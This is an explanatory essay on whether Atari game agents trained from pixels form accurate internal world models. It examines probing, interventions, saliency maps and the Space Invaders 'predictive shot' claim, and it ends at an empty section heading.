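# Do game-playing agents that learn from raw sensory input build accurate internal world models?

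## What an internal world model is and how it can be tested

A game-playing agent is a program that receives observations of a game and chooses actions in it. Since the early 2010s, researchers have trained such agents on little more than screen pixels and a score, and some of them outplay expert humans. An internal world model is, loosely, the agent's internal representation of the game, such as where things are, how they move, and what an action will lead to. People disagree about whether agents that learn to play well from pixels also form such a model, partly because they define the term differently. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a bare rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Under a definition that broad, every competent agent has a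 world model, so investigating the question requires a narrower one.

### An agent and its game

In Space Invaders, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending invaders. The Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* documents a version that researchers use, which has six actions: do nothing, fire, move left, move right, move left while firing, and move right while firing. The player earns points for shooting invaders, and those in the back rows are worth more. The game ends when the player loses every life or the invaders reach the earth.

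An agent's observation is what it receives at each step, here an image of 210 by 160 colored pixels. The game state consists of the facts that determine what can happen next, and the screen may not show all of them. For example, a still image shows where a bomb is but not which way it is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave their agent the last four frames together, shrunk and converted to gray. To save computing time, they showed the agent only every fourth frame of a game. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible in those frames, so they were part of the game state but missing from the observation until the researchers switched to every third frame.

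After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that in these games is the change in score. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Many agents reach a policy by way of a value estimate, a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given situation. The total usually discounts later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives fifty steps from now counts for about 0.61 of a point today. The agent that Mnih and colleagues built, the Deep Q-Network, is a neural network that takes in the stacked frames and puts out one value estimate for each possible action, having adjusted those estimates over millions of frames of its own play. Its policy is then simply to take the action with the highest number.

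Mnih and colleagues plotted these estimates during a stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy had gone. The network predicted a sum of rewards, not the torpedo's position in the next frame, so two futures that look nothing alike but lead to the same total reward would get the same number. A network could produce this curve by working out the torpedo's flight, or by associating a torpedo shape close to an enemy shape with reward.

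### Agents with and without a built-in model

The Deep Q-Network is a model-free agent. It learns from samples of play and has no component designed to predict how the game will unfold. A model-based agent has a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu explains that a model-based agent can test candidate actions in its predictive model before choosing one, whereas a model-free agent learns a policy or value estimate directly from experience.

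A "model-free" agent is built without a world model, but its network may still learn one in training. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that we know where the model is in a model-based agent because the designers put it there. It also mentions reports of model-free navigation agents that developed something like an internal map, though no part of them was built to hold one. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between explicit models, which can be run forward to produce forecasts, and implicit ones, whose predictive structure is somewhere in the policy or its representations and cannot be run on its own. An experimenter can compare an explicit model's forecasts with the real game, frame by frame, but an implicit model has to be inferred, and most of the disagreement is about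 what evidence justifies that inference.

### Three things "it has a model" can mean

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Saying that an agent has a model of the game can mean several things. It might mean that the network's activity encodes the current state of the game, including the ball's position and direction, the paddle's position, and the remaining bricks. This is a state representation. It might mean that the network can predict the next state from the current state and an action, which makes it a predictive model. Or it might mean that the agent uses its predictions to choose actions, for example moving the paddle left because the network has predicted that the ball will come down on the left.

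People conflate these claims, but an agent can have a state representation without a predictive model, or a predictive model that plays no part in its choices. For example, a policy that always keeps the paddle under the ball never misses if the paddle is fast enough. It needs only the ball's column and the paddle's column, not a forecast, yet a spectator would see the paddle in the right place whenever the ball arrives. Conversely, a program that generates video of a game may forecast it well without choosing any actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the two by role: the world model describes how states change, and the planner picks actions based on a goal. According to the paper, treating them as one hides whether a failure came from wrong predictions or from bad use of right ones.

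*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a lookup table, a fixed list of memorized answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which can give the order of the planets but not where they will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can give tomorrow's positions but not what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Answering that requires a simulator that includes the forces. A state representation corresponds to the map. The predictive models that people attribute to game agents correspond at least to the orrery and often, by implication, to the simulator.

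### A definition that an experiment can check

Li and colleagues set out to define the map, in a form precise enough to test. Their definition fits in one diagram.

```
        f₁          f₂
   X ──────▶  Z  ──────▶  Y
   ▲          │
 α │          │ g
   │          ▼
   W ──────▶  M
        φ
```

W is the world, and X is the input that the network gets by observing it (α). Z is the activity at some layer inside the network, and Y is the output. The function f₁ computes Z from X, and f₂ computes Y from Z. For an Atari agent, W could be the 128 bytes of the console's memory, X the stacked frames, Z the few hundred numbers in a hidden layer, and Y the value estimates. M is a simplified version of the world. In Breakout, M might contain only the columns of the ball and the paddle.

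There are two routes from W to M. One takes the relevant facts directly from the world (φ). The other goes through the network: observe, compute as far as the hidden layer, then read the facts off the activity with a map g. The layer contains the world model M if both routes always arrive at the same place:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input comes from a camera, and M is the robot's place on a floor plan.

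The test is meaningful only if g is simple. If any function were allowed, one could pick g at random, call its output M, define φ as the path from the world through the network and g to M, and claim to have found a world model. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The common choice for g is a linear map, in which each fact is a weighted sum of the activities. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, they accept a φ that a person can describe in words. They also accept approximate equality, since networks are rarely exact. An approximate fit is evidence of a model that explains part of the behavior, and miscellaneous rules of thumb may explain the rest.

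Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases. One is that the model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple map gets the same facts directly from the input. Suppose a toy screen is black except for one white pixel, the ball. Multiplying each pixel's brightness (0 or 1) by its column number and adding the results gives the ball's column. Subtracting the total for the oldest of the four input frames from the total for the newest gives a number proportional to the ball's sideways speed. Both are weighted sums of raw pixels, so finding position and speed in a hidden layer with a linear map would not show that the network had learned them. If the screen also showed a paddle, no weighted sum of its pixels could determine, for every pair of positions, whether the ball and paddle were in the same column, so finding that fact with a linear map would meet the condition. Real Atari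 screens are more cluttered, but the input may still make some facts easy to extract. Li and colleagues support this concern with a theorem of Floris Takens, which says that for a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number usually contain a distorted copy of the system's entire dynamics. A stack of frames may therefore contain much of the information about the game before a network processes it.

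The model is *emergent* if no simple map recovers it from the network's output either. A network trained to report the mood of a text will represent that mood in its last layers, so finding it there does not show that the network has an emergent model. Likewise, a game-playing agent trained to estimate value will have activity that signals when a reward is near.

The remaining condition is that the model be *causal*. A network might contain a perfect copy of the game that the rest of the network does not use. To exclude this, Li and colleagues require that some varying aspect of the output depend on M in a predictable way. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held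 it at one, it wrote positive text. The unit affects the output but does not determine which character comes next, so the model is causal but incomplete. A complete causal model would determine the output entirely.

These conditions do not test whether an agent can predict what happens next in the game. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work and state that they do not require any ability to simulate. An agent could meet every condition, with a learned, emergent and causal representation of the present, and still be unable to predict a single frame, so claims about prediction need separate evidence.

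### Perfect play without a model

Other researchers define a world model by behavior alone. Li and colleagues reject that definition, using tic-tac-toe as a counterexample. A program could look up the right answer for every sequence of moves in a table. The table would not be large, because the nine squares can fill up in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. The program would never make a mistake, but it seems unhelpful to call it a model of the game.

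In the diagram, the only thing between input and output is a row number. Two move sequences that lead to the same position may be in rows 12 and 90,417, and those numbers don't show that the boards are identical. A map g with a separate setting for each row could return the correct board every time, but only because the boards would be stored in g itself, and g would fail on any row left out when it was built. This is a second reason to insist on simple maps and to test them on cases not used to fit them.

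An Atari agent can't rely on a stored action for every screen, because it keeps meeting screens it has never seen. The console's 128 bytes of memory allow 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, although play reaches only a tiny fraction of them. The more serious alternative explanation for good play without a world model is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. At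 least three rules fitted the training data, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures could not have shown which one the network had learned.

Pong has a shortcut of this kind, because the enemy's paddle normally moves along with the ball, and an agent can return the ball by tracking the paddle instead. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows an agent that reached the maximum score in training while relying on such a cue, which stops working as soon as the enemy behaves differently. The agent may well represent the enemy's paddle accurately, and the paddle is a real part of the game state, but the agent lacks the part that returning the ball actually depends on. So it seems better to ask which facts of the game an agent represents than whether it has a model.

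### Four kinds of test

The easiest evidence to collect comes from watching the agent play. Scores and recordings show that it can handle the situations that arise, which rules out many theories of how it works, but they provide little evidence about which of the remaining theories is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, that two networks can produce identical outputs and still compute them in radically different ways. Observed play is also the easiest evidence to over-interpret, because people describe skilled play in words that imply foresight without noticing that they have added an interpretation.

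Altering the game reveals more, since an experimenter can break a correlation that always held in training. In 2025, Quanta Magazine described a case outside games in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked one percent of the streets at random. Somebody with a coherent street map can route around a closure. But a collapse can have other causes. Unfamiliar pixels may disrupt the network's recognition of objects while leaving its model of their motion intact. And if the alteration changes the rules, even a flawless model of the old game will make wrong predictions about the new one. The fairest alterations keep the rules and break only the correlation, for example by changing how the enemy paddle in Pong moves but not how the ball bounces. An agent that still plays well after such a change did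 not depend on that correlation, though it may depend on another.

Probing tests whether a particular fact can be read from a network's internal activity. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and Belinkov (2021) reviews later work on the method in *Probing Classifiers*. The experimenter records a layer's activity over many frames, notes the true value of some fact for each frame, such as the ball's column, and trains a small classifier or regression to predict that value from the activity. If the probe does well on new frames, the layer contains the information. Comparing this result with the same probe's performance on raw pixels or an untrained network helps show whether training put the information there. Even then, the agent may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features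 that a probe relied on with those that affected a network's true-or-false answers. Changing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but did not change the network's answers, although a smaller, shared set of features affected both.

Probes for future states can also mislead, because a linear probe can recover a ball's future position from a network that represents only the present. In free flight, the ball's position after k frames is x + kv, where x is its current position and v its velocity, so the probe can compute it as a weighted sum of the two. The test becomes informative when the ball is about to bounce, because x + kv no longer gives its position after the bounce.

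In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both interventions and probes on a network that counts shapes in an image and has separate activity for each patch. They copied the activity for one object from a run with two objects into a run with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes there read the count poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activity had no effect, so probes alone would have misidentified the layers where this activity affects the answer.

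Changing a network's activity can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behavior through a pathway the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful intervention as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. More specific effects are better evidence. If an experimenter rewrites the activity that encodes the ball's column and the paddle only jitters, that shows little. If the experimenter tries several false columns and the paddle goes to each one, the agent is almost certainly acting on a representation of where the ball is. To show that it acts on a prediction, the experimenter would need to get the same result by rewriting activity that encodes a future event, one that a simple formula could not calculate from the present.

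## Space Invaders: the claim that the agent predicts enemies and fires ahead

The best-known claim that a game agent acts on predictions is based on a single shot in Space Invaders. In the Strachey Lecture at Oxford on February 24, 2016, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, showed a video of a Deep Q-Network playing the game before training and after about a day of it (University of Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, 2016). Hassabis said the trained agent played better than any human could and that every bullet hit something. Invaders speed up as their numbers fall, and he asked the audience to watch the "predictive shot" that brought down the last one. He concluded that the system had built up "very accurate models, implicit models of what's happening in this game". The quotations come from a machine-made transcript on the University of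 Oxford's podcast site, which may get small words wrong, but the sense is clear.

About seven minutes later, Hassabis contrasted AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, with the Atari agents. He said the Atari agents were "really a kind of stimulus response system" that learned to process the screen and pick the action that would maximize the score at that moment, without much long-term planning.

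The two views are compatible. A network's activity could encode the state of the game accurately and determine its actions directly, without any forecast. In that case, "predictive" describes how the shot looks to a spectator, and "model" means a representation of the game's state. But most of the audience probably did not understand the claim that way. Earlier in the lecture, Hassabis had said that an agent's first job is to build a model of its environment and its second is to use the model to predict what will happen next, which makes planning possible. A shot that meets a moving target looks like a clear example of the second job.

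The publicity a year earlier had made more modest claims about what went on inside the agent. In *HAL wins*, an Associated Press story, Borenstein (2015) reported Hassabis as saying that by some standards the program was not even as smart as a toddler, because it could not transfer what it learned from one situation to another and did not grasp abstract concepts. Hassabis also said it did badly at Ms. Pac-Man because that game involves more planning ahead. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work, told Choi, in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, that the system learned essentially by pressing keys at random and figuring out when this led to high scores. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) went further in *From Pixels to Actions*, crediting the agent with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies", such as digging a tunnel through the side of the wall in Breakout so that the ball bounces around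 behind it. But the training method can produce a strategy whose rewards come late without the agent having foreseen them.

### From four frames to six numbers

Mnih and colleagues stacked four frames, each a grayscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016) explains that these frames are not consecutive, because the agent skips frames and repeats its last action in between. The console produces 60 frames a second. In Space Invaders, the 2013 agent used every third frame, so it chose an action 20 times a second and its stack reached back 0.15 seconds.

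Comparing the four frames reveals an invader's speed only if the invader moves during the 0.15 seconds they span. An invader that moves less often could be in the same place in all four, and the agent would then have to infer its speed from something else, such as the number of invaders left.

The 2015 version of the agent, described in DeepMind's *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, went back to using every fourth frame for all games. To keep blinking objects such as the lasers visible, it combined each frame with the one just before it, taking the brighter value of each pixel. In both versions, people had to adjust the input before the network could take the lasers into account.

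The stack then goes through convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. In the first layer each filter covers all four frames, so it can respond to movement, for example by giving weight to a bright spot on the left of its patch in the oldest frame and on the right in the newest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the dimensions of the *Nature* network:

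| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| First | 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moved 4 pixels at a time |
| Second | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moved 2 positions at a time |
| Third | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moved 1 position at a time |
| Fourth | 512 units, each connected to everything in the third layer |
| Output | one value estimate for each action, so six in Space Invaders |

These dimensions limit where in the network aiming could take place. Each unit in the third layer depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels of the shrunken screen. An invader high on the screen is more than 36 pixels from the cannon at the bottom, so no unit in the first three layers receives information about both. The network can compare their horizontal positions only in the fourth layer, so that is the natural place to look for anything like a prediction of where a shot will land.

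The network also computes its six numbers in one pass and has no loop for simulating the game step by step. If it predicts where an invader will be 30 steps from now, it must use something like a formula, in a couple of layers.

### Learning from the next step

Training adjusts the weights so that each value estimate agrees better with what happens next. Write Q(s, a) for the estimate the network gives to action a in situation s. The agent takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′. The target for the estimate is

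y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new situation, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in the 2015 agent. Training changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))².

Suppose a hit earns a reward of 1, and ignore all later rewards. One step before the shot arrives, the best estimate should approach 0.99. Once it does, the estimate for the step before that has a target of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The value spreads backward until it reaches the moment of firing. If the shot takes 30 steps to arrive, firing at the right moment is eventually worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The network never has to forecast 30 steps ahead. Each correction compares two neighboring steps, and a long chain of these corrections gives the agent a reason to fire at an invader that is still well to one side.

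The same arithmetic produces a rising curve like the one for Seaquest. In the simplified case, the estimate rises from 0.74 at firing to 0.90 with ten steps left and 0.99 with one step left. These values measure how soon the reward will come, not where any object is.

The estimate does contain a kind of prediction. If the network assigns a higher value to firing when the shot will hit than when it will miss, it has predicted one future event, a collision. That requires some information about the invader's position and motion, but not the invader's column at every step along the way, which one would expect an accurate model of the game to predict.

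The agent chooses some actions at random, all of them at first and later one in ten, so it tries shots from many positions, including bad ones. It also learns from a store of its last million steps, a technique called experience replay. In the 2015 settings, the network trains on 32 randomly chosen steps after every four new ones, so it uses each step about eight times on average. The random order also breaks up runs of very similar consecutive frames. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely without replay. Each stored step includes the frames that came next, so the store contains the data needed to learn to predict frames, but the training error never compares a predicted frame with a real one.

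### What the scores and value estimates say about accuracy

Narrating the video in the lecture, Hassabis also said that the agent had learned that the pink mothership, which crosses the top of the screen, is worth the most points. The training method makes this doubtful. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all the games, and they noted that the agent therefore could not tell large rewards from small ones. The 2015 agent clipped its rewards in the same way. If the agent in the video was trained like the published ones, it got the same reward for hitting a mothership as for hitting an ordinary invader. It shot the mothership down as it would any target that gave a reward, and the explanation about points came from a spectator who knew the scoring. A spectator could easily do the same with a shot that lands ahead of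 a moving invader, and explain it as a prediction.

"Very accurate" is also hard to reconcile with how badly these networks estimated reward, the one thing they were trained to estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* found that the Deep Q-Network's value estimates were too high in all 49 games tested. This happens because the training target uses the highest of the estimated action values, and when estimates contain random errors, the highest is likely to be one whose error is positive. If all m actions are really worth the same and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or about 0.71 for six actions. Overestimation did not always hurt play. In Pong, the agent overestimated slightly and still played optimally, since choosing well requires only that the best action have the highest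 estimate. Good play therefore doesn't show that the value estimates are accurate, let alone that the network contains some other accurate model it was not trained to build.

The agent's skill was real, but "better than any human" overstated it. The 2013 agent averaged 581 points at Space Invaders against 3,690 for an expert human, and Mnih and colleagues counted the game among those that need a strategy over long time scales. The 2015 agent averaged 1,975.5, modestly more than the 1,652.3 of one professional games tester, while random play scored 148. The tester scored less than half as much as the 2013 expert, though comparison between the two papers is rough because the 2015 agent's games stopped at five minutes. In the month of the lecture, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) already reported 23,846 for a newer agent with a form of memory.

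The results rule out one simpler explanation, that the agent had memorized a fixed sequence of button presses. The 2015 tests began with a random number of idle frames and mixed random actions into play. Other researchers started the agent from 100 positions taken from a human expert's games. In that harder test it still scored 1,449.7 at Space Invaders, nearly ten times what random play had earned from the normal start. The agent was responding to what was on the screen, and the dispute is about whether that involved predicting where enemies would move.

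### The same shot from a prediction and from a rule

We can learn little from a successful shot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a shot climbs 4 pixels a step, and the last invader is 120 pixels above the cannon, moving right at 1 pixel a step. The shot takes 120 / 4 = 30 steps to reach the invader's height, and the invader moves 30 pixels in that time, so the cannon should be 30 pixels to the right of the invader's position when it fires. If the invader is 8 pixels wide, a shot more than 4 pixels from its center misses.

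One agent represents the invader's position and speed, predicts where the invader will be when the shot arrives, and fires from that column. Another agent has learned only to fire when the invader is 30 pixels short of the cannon's column and approaching. In this situation both agents fire at the same moment, so a viewer could not tell them apart on video.

The fixed rule fails in a real game because the invaders descend as the game goes on. When they are 80 pixels up, the correct lead is 20 pixels, and a lead of 30 misses. A slightly better rule, leading by a quarter of the height, works at every height as long as the speed stays the same. The table compares the leads in four situations.

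| Situation | Correct lead | Rule: "30 pixels" | Rule: "a quarter of the height" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels up, usual speed | 30 | 30, hits | 30, hits |
| 80 pixels up, usual speed | 20 | 30, misses | 20, hits |
| 120 pixels up, half speed | 15 | 30, misses | 30, misses |
| 120 pixels up, usual speed, turns at a wall 25 pixels away | 20 | 30, misses | 30, misses |

In the last row the invader takes 25 steps to reach the wall and spends the other 5 coming back, so it ends up 20 pixels ahead of where it started. (Real invaders also drop a row when they turn, which the example leaves out.)

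The last invader is an especially easy target for a rule of this kind. The invaders' speed depends on how many are left, so the last one moves at much the same speed every time, and the shot's speed is constant too. A fast target with a consistent speed is easier for a learner than a slow one whose speed varies, even though hitting a small, fast target impresses spectators. The agent need not even measure the speed, since a nearly empty screen is enough to indicate it. An agent that relied on the empty screen would be using a shortcut, because the invader's motion determines the correct lead.

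There is a reasonable case on the other side. The agent has to shoot invaders at many heights and speeds over the course of a game, and a network with 512 units in its main layer can't keep a separate rule for each combination. It may be cheaper for it to represent height and speed and combine them in one formula:

lead = invader's speed × height / shot's speed

An agent that computed this formula would get the third row of the table right. That seems to count as a prediction, since the formula gives the invader's future position relative to its present one. So "rule" and "prediction" are the ends of a range, and an agent's place on it depends on how many of the facts that determine the outcome also change its shot. Hassabis may have been right that the agent was some way towards prediction. But even the full formula fails at the wall, because it only forecasts the position of one object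 moving in a straight line. An accurate model of Space Invaders would have to cover much more.

### Fielders, flies and dragonflies

Biologists have debated the same question for decades about animals that catch moving targets, because the animals cannot report whether they made a prediction. On one well-known account, a baseball outfielder reaches a fly ball by adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze steady, without predicting where the ball will land.

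Predators can use a similar rule. If the direction from hunter to prey stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course, as sailors know from watching other ships. A hunter can keep to such a course by proportional navigation:

rate of turning = N × rate at which the direction to the target rotates

where N is a constant. If the target drifts left in the hunter's view, the hunter turns left, faster than the drift. The rule contains no future position, but the path that results heads for one. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, reconstructed in three dimensions the flights of robber flies and killer flies after moving targets, and found that a feedback rule of this type explained how both species intercept.

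Dragonflies are a harder case. They catch between 83 and 97 percent of the prey they go after, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, and they head for where the prey will be. Their paths look like proportional navigation, but several other guidance strategies fit those paths equally well, according to the same review. Dragonflies also seem to hold a constant bearing only for a short time just before capture (Chance 2019, *Strategies of dragonfly interception*). Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tracked the head and body of dragonflies separately. They found that the head turned in anticipation to keep the prey in view, compensating for both the dragonfly's movements and the prey's, and that vision served mainly for reacting to unexpected moves. They took this as evidence that dragonflies have internal models of their own bodies and of the prey's motion. The timing of the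 head movements was better evidence than the path because a purely reactive system has to lag behind what it reacts to.

Research on people provides even stronger evidence. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*, people chasing an opponent sometimes changed direction before they could have perceived the opponent turning, and sometimes when the opponent did not turn at all. These mistaken turns are excellent evidence of prediction, since there was nothing to react to. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* concludes that fish combine internal models with feedback, forecasting their own motion and the prey's separately.

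The comparison with Space Invaders is imperfect because a fly or an outfielder can correct course until the last moment, but the agent can't steer a shot after firing it. Steady-angle rules therefore can't explain the leading shot, and everything that determines whether the shot hits has to influence the agent before it fires. This slightly favors Hassabis's claim. However, the agent practiced on targets that moved at the same speed every time, which an insect rarely gets to do.

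### What a decisive test would look like

The animal studies suggest looking for a situation in which each explanation predicts a different action, preferably a different mistake. Such situations are much easier to set up in Atari games than in experiments with dragonflies. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that the console's memory and the joystick input are together enough to infer the emulator's next state. An experimenter can therefore save a game with one invader left, change a few bytes, and find out exactly what would follow from any shot.

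Take the invented numbers again. The last invader is at column 140, 120 pixels up, moving right toward a wall at column 150, but the experimenter has slowed it to half a pixel a step. Invaders move slowly in every game while there are many of them, and they turn at walls in every game. Only the combination of a lone invader and a low speed is new. The explanations now give different answers about where the cannon should be when it fires:

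| What the agent has learned | Column it fires from |
|---|---|
| A prediction that includes both the speed and the turn | 145 |
| The formula for straight-line motion | 155 |
| Leads learned near walls at the last invader's usual speed | 130 |

The invader reaches the wall in 20 steps and moves back 5 pixels in the remaining 10, so only a shot from column 145 hits. The formula ignores the wall and puts the invader at column 155 (140 + 15). An agent that has learned from experience where to fire near walls, but assumes the usual speed, allows for 10 pixels out and 20 back, so it fires from column 130.

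The experimenter also would not have to wait for the agent to shoot, because the Deep Q-Network gives a value to every action. They could place the cannon at each column in turn, let the game run until all four frames show the new speed, and record how much higher the network values firing than doing nothing. The column where that difference peaks is the network's estimate of the best place to fire from. Repeating this over many heights, speeds and distances from the wall would show which of these shift the peak and by how much. It would also help address the possibility that changing the game may simply make the network's values unreliable. In that case the peaks would be scattered, whereas the peaks of an agent relying on a learned lead would be off by a specific amount.

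If the peaks always fell at the correct column, the agent would have passed a test that no simple rule passes, and it would make sense to search the 512-unit layer for activity that encodes the point of impact. If changing that activity to encode a false point sent the cannon there, that would come close to proving the claim. If the peaks instead stayed where the usual speed would put them, the "predictive shot" would be a well-practiced reaction.

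Neither the lecture nor the 2013 paper reports such a measurement, or even how often the agent hit the last invader compared with an agent that fires constantly. Later researchers have done parts of this test. They have mapped which areas of the screen affect an agent's choices while it aims, and have changed the game's rules and shields to see whether it still plays well.

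## Saliency maps: what the Atari agents respond to on the screen

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of the screen affects a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents such maps for agents playing Space Invaders, Pong and Breakout. The Space Invaders agent seemed to pick out individual invaders and track them before firing.

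Greydanus and colleagues trained these agents with A3C rather than as Deep Q-Networks. In A3C, one network produces both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). The network had a memory layer of 256 units that carried information from step to step. It received one frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time, so it could get an invader's speed only from this memory. Each agent trained for 40 million frames and ended up scoring well above humans.

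### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

To make a map, the researchers ran the network on a frame and recorded its outputs. They then blurred a small patch of that frame, left the earlier frames alone, ran the network again, and measured how much the outputs changed. The altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · B

where I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that equals 1 at the center of the patch and fades to 0 over several pixels.

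The network gives each action a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the patch for the policy is half the squared change in the scores, summed over all actions:

S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

For the value estimate V, the saliency is ½ (V − V′)². Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring an invader lowers the score for firing from 2.0 to 1.2, raises the score for moving left from 0.5 to 0.9, and changes nothing else. Then S = ½ (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. The map for one frame comes from repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs.

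The formula squares each change in the scores, which removes its direction, so a patch that makes the agent fire looks the same as one that stops it from firing. The scores can also change without affecting behavior. If blurring a patch raised all six scores in Space Invaders by 1, S would be 3, but the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

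Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related problem in Deep Q-Networks. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers. This should change any map that reflects the agent's decision, but the maps made by this method changed relatively little. When they counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to those weights.

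They also tested whether the pixels that a map ranks highest matter, by starting from a screen of filler and uncovering those pixels first. None of the five methods they compared did well on every version of this test. In Space Invaders, with random noise as the filler, randomly generated maps restored the agent's preference for its chosen action about as well as the real ones did.

Saliency maps can also fail to show what an agent predicts. Blurring a patch of plain black leaves it black, so empty background far from any object has zero saliency, however the agent uses it. The place where a shot will meet an invader is often empty when the agent fires, and the method then can't highlight it, even if the agent has predicted it correctly.

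Greydanus and colleagues tested their method in a case where they knew what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent would take, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents given real hints. So the method can find a cue that determines an agent's actions, at least when the cue is a few isolated pixels.

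### Tracking invaders and ignoring the ball

Greydanus and colleagues could not tell without saliency maps whether their Space Invaders agent was aiming at individual invaders or "spraying" shots at dense clusters. The actor's map highlighted one invader, the agent fired at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same invader shortly before the hit. Maps of half-trained agents showed no such tracking. Those agents responded mostly to the shield in front of the cannon and seemed to fire upward without aiming.

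This gives some support to Hassabis's claim about the predictive shot. An agent can't deliberately fire ahead of an invader that has no effect on its actions, and the maps indicate that a particular invader did affect them. But they don't show how the agent decided how far ahead to aim. Blurring the invader would disturb both an agent that forecasts its position and one that follows a fixed 30-pixel rule, so the map would have a bright spot on the invader in either case. The critic's highlight doesn't distinguish the two either, since a value estimate can rise before a reward without such a forecast.

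The evidence for tracking is also informal. The researchers watched saliency maps of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and noted what stood out. They did not report how often the agent went on to hit the highlighted invader.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the saliency map was bright on the agent's paddle and almost blank elsewhere, even on the ball. After the shot, the map was bright only on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent always moved in the same way.

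A blank spot on the ball in the saliency map could come from either a memorized routine or a good internal forecast. The researchers blurred only the newest frame, and an agent that had already worked out the ball's path and stored it in memory would have little need for the newest picture of the ball. Sending the ball in at an unfamiliar angle would help separate the two explanations, since a memorized routine would put the paddle in the usual place.

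The researchers briefly tested the agents' memory by reducing its activity by one percent and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, though they cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In Space Invaders, where the agent needs memory to work out an invader's speed, they found its role less clear.

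### Changing the game instead of the pixels

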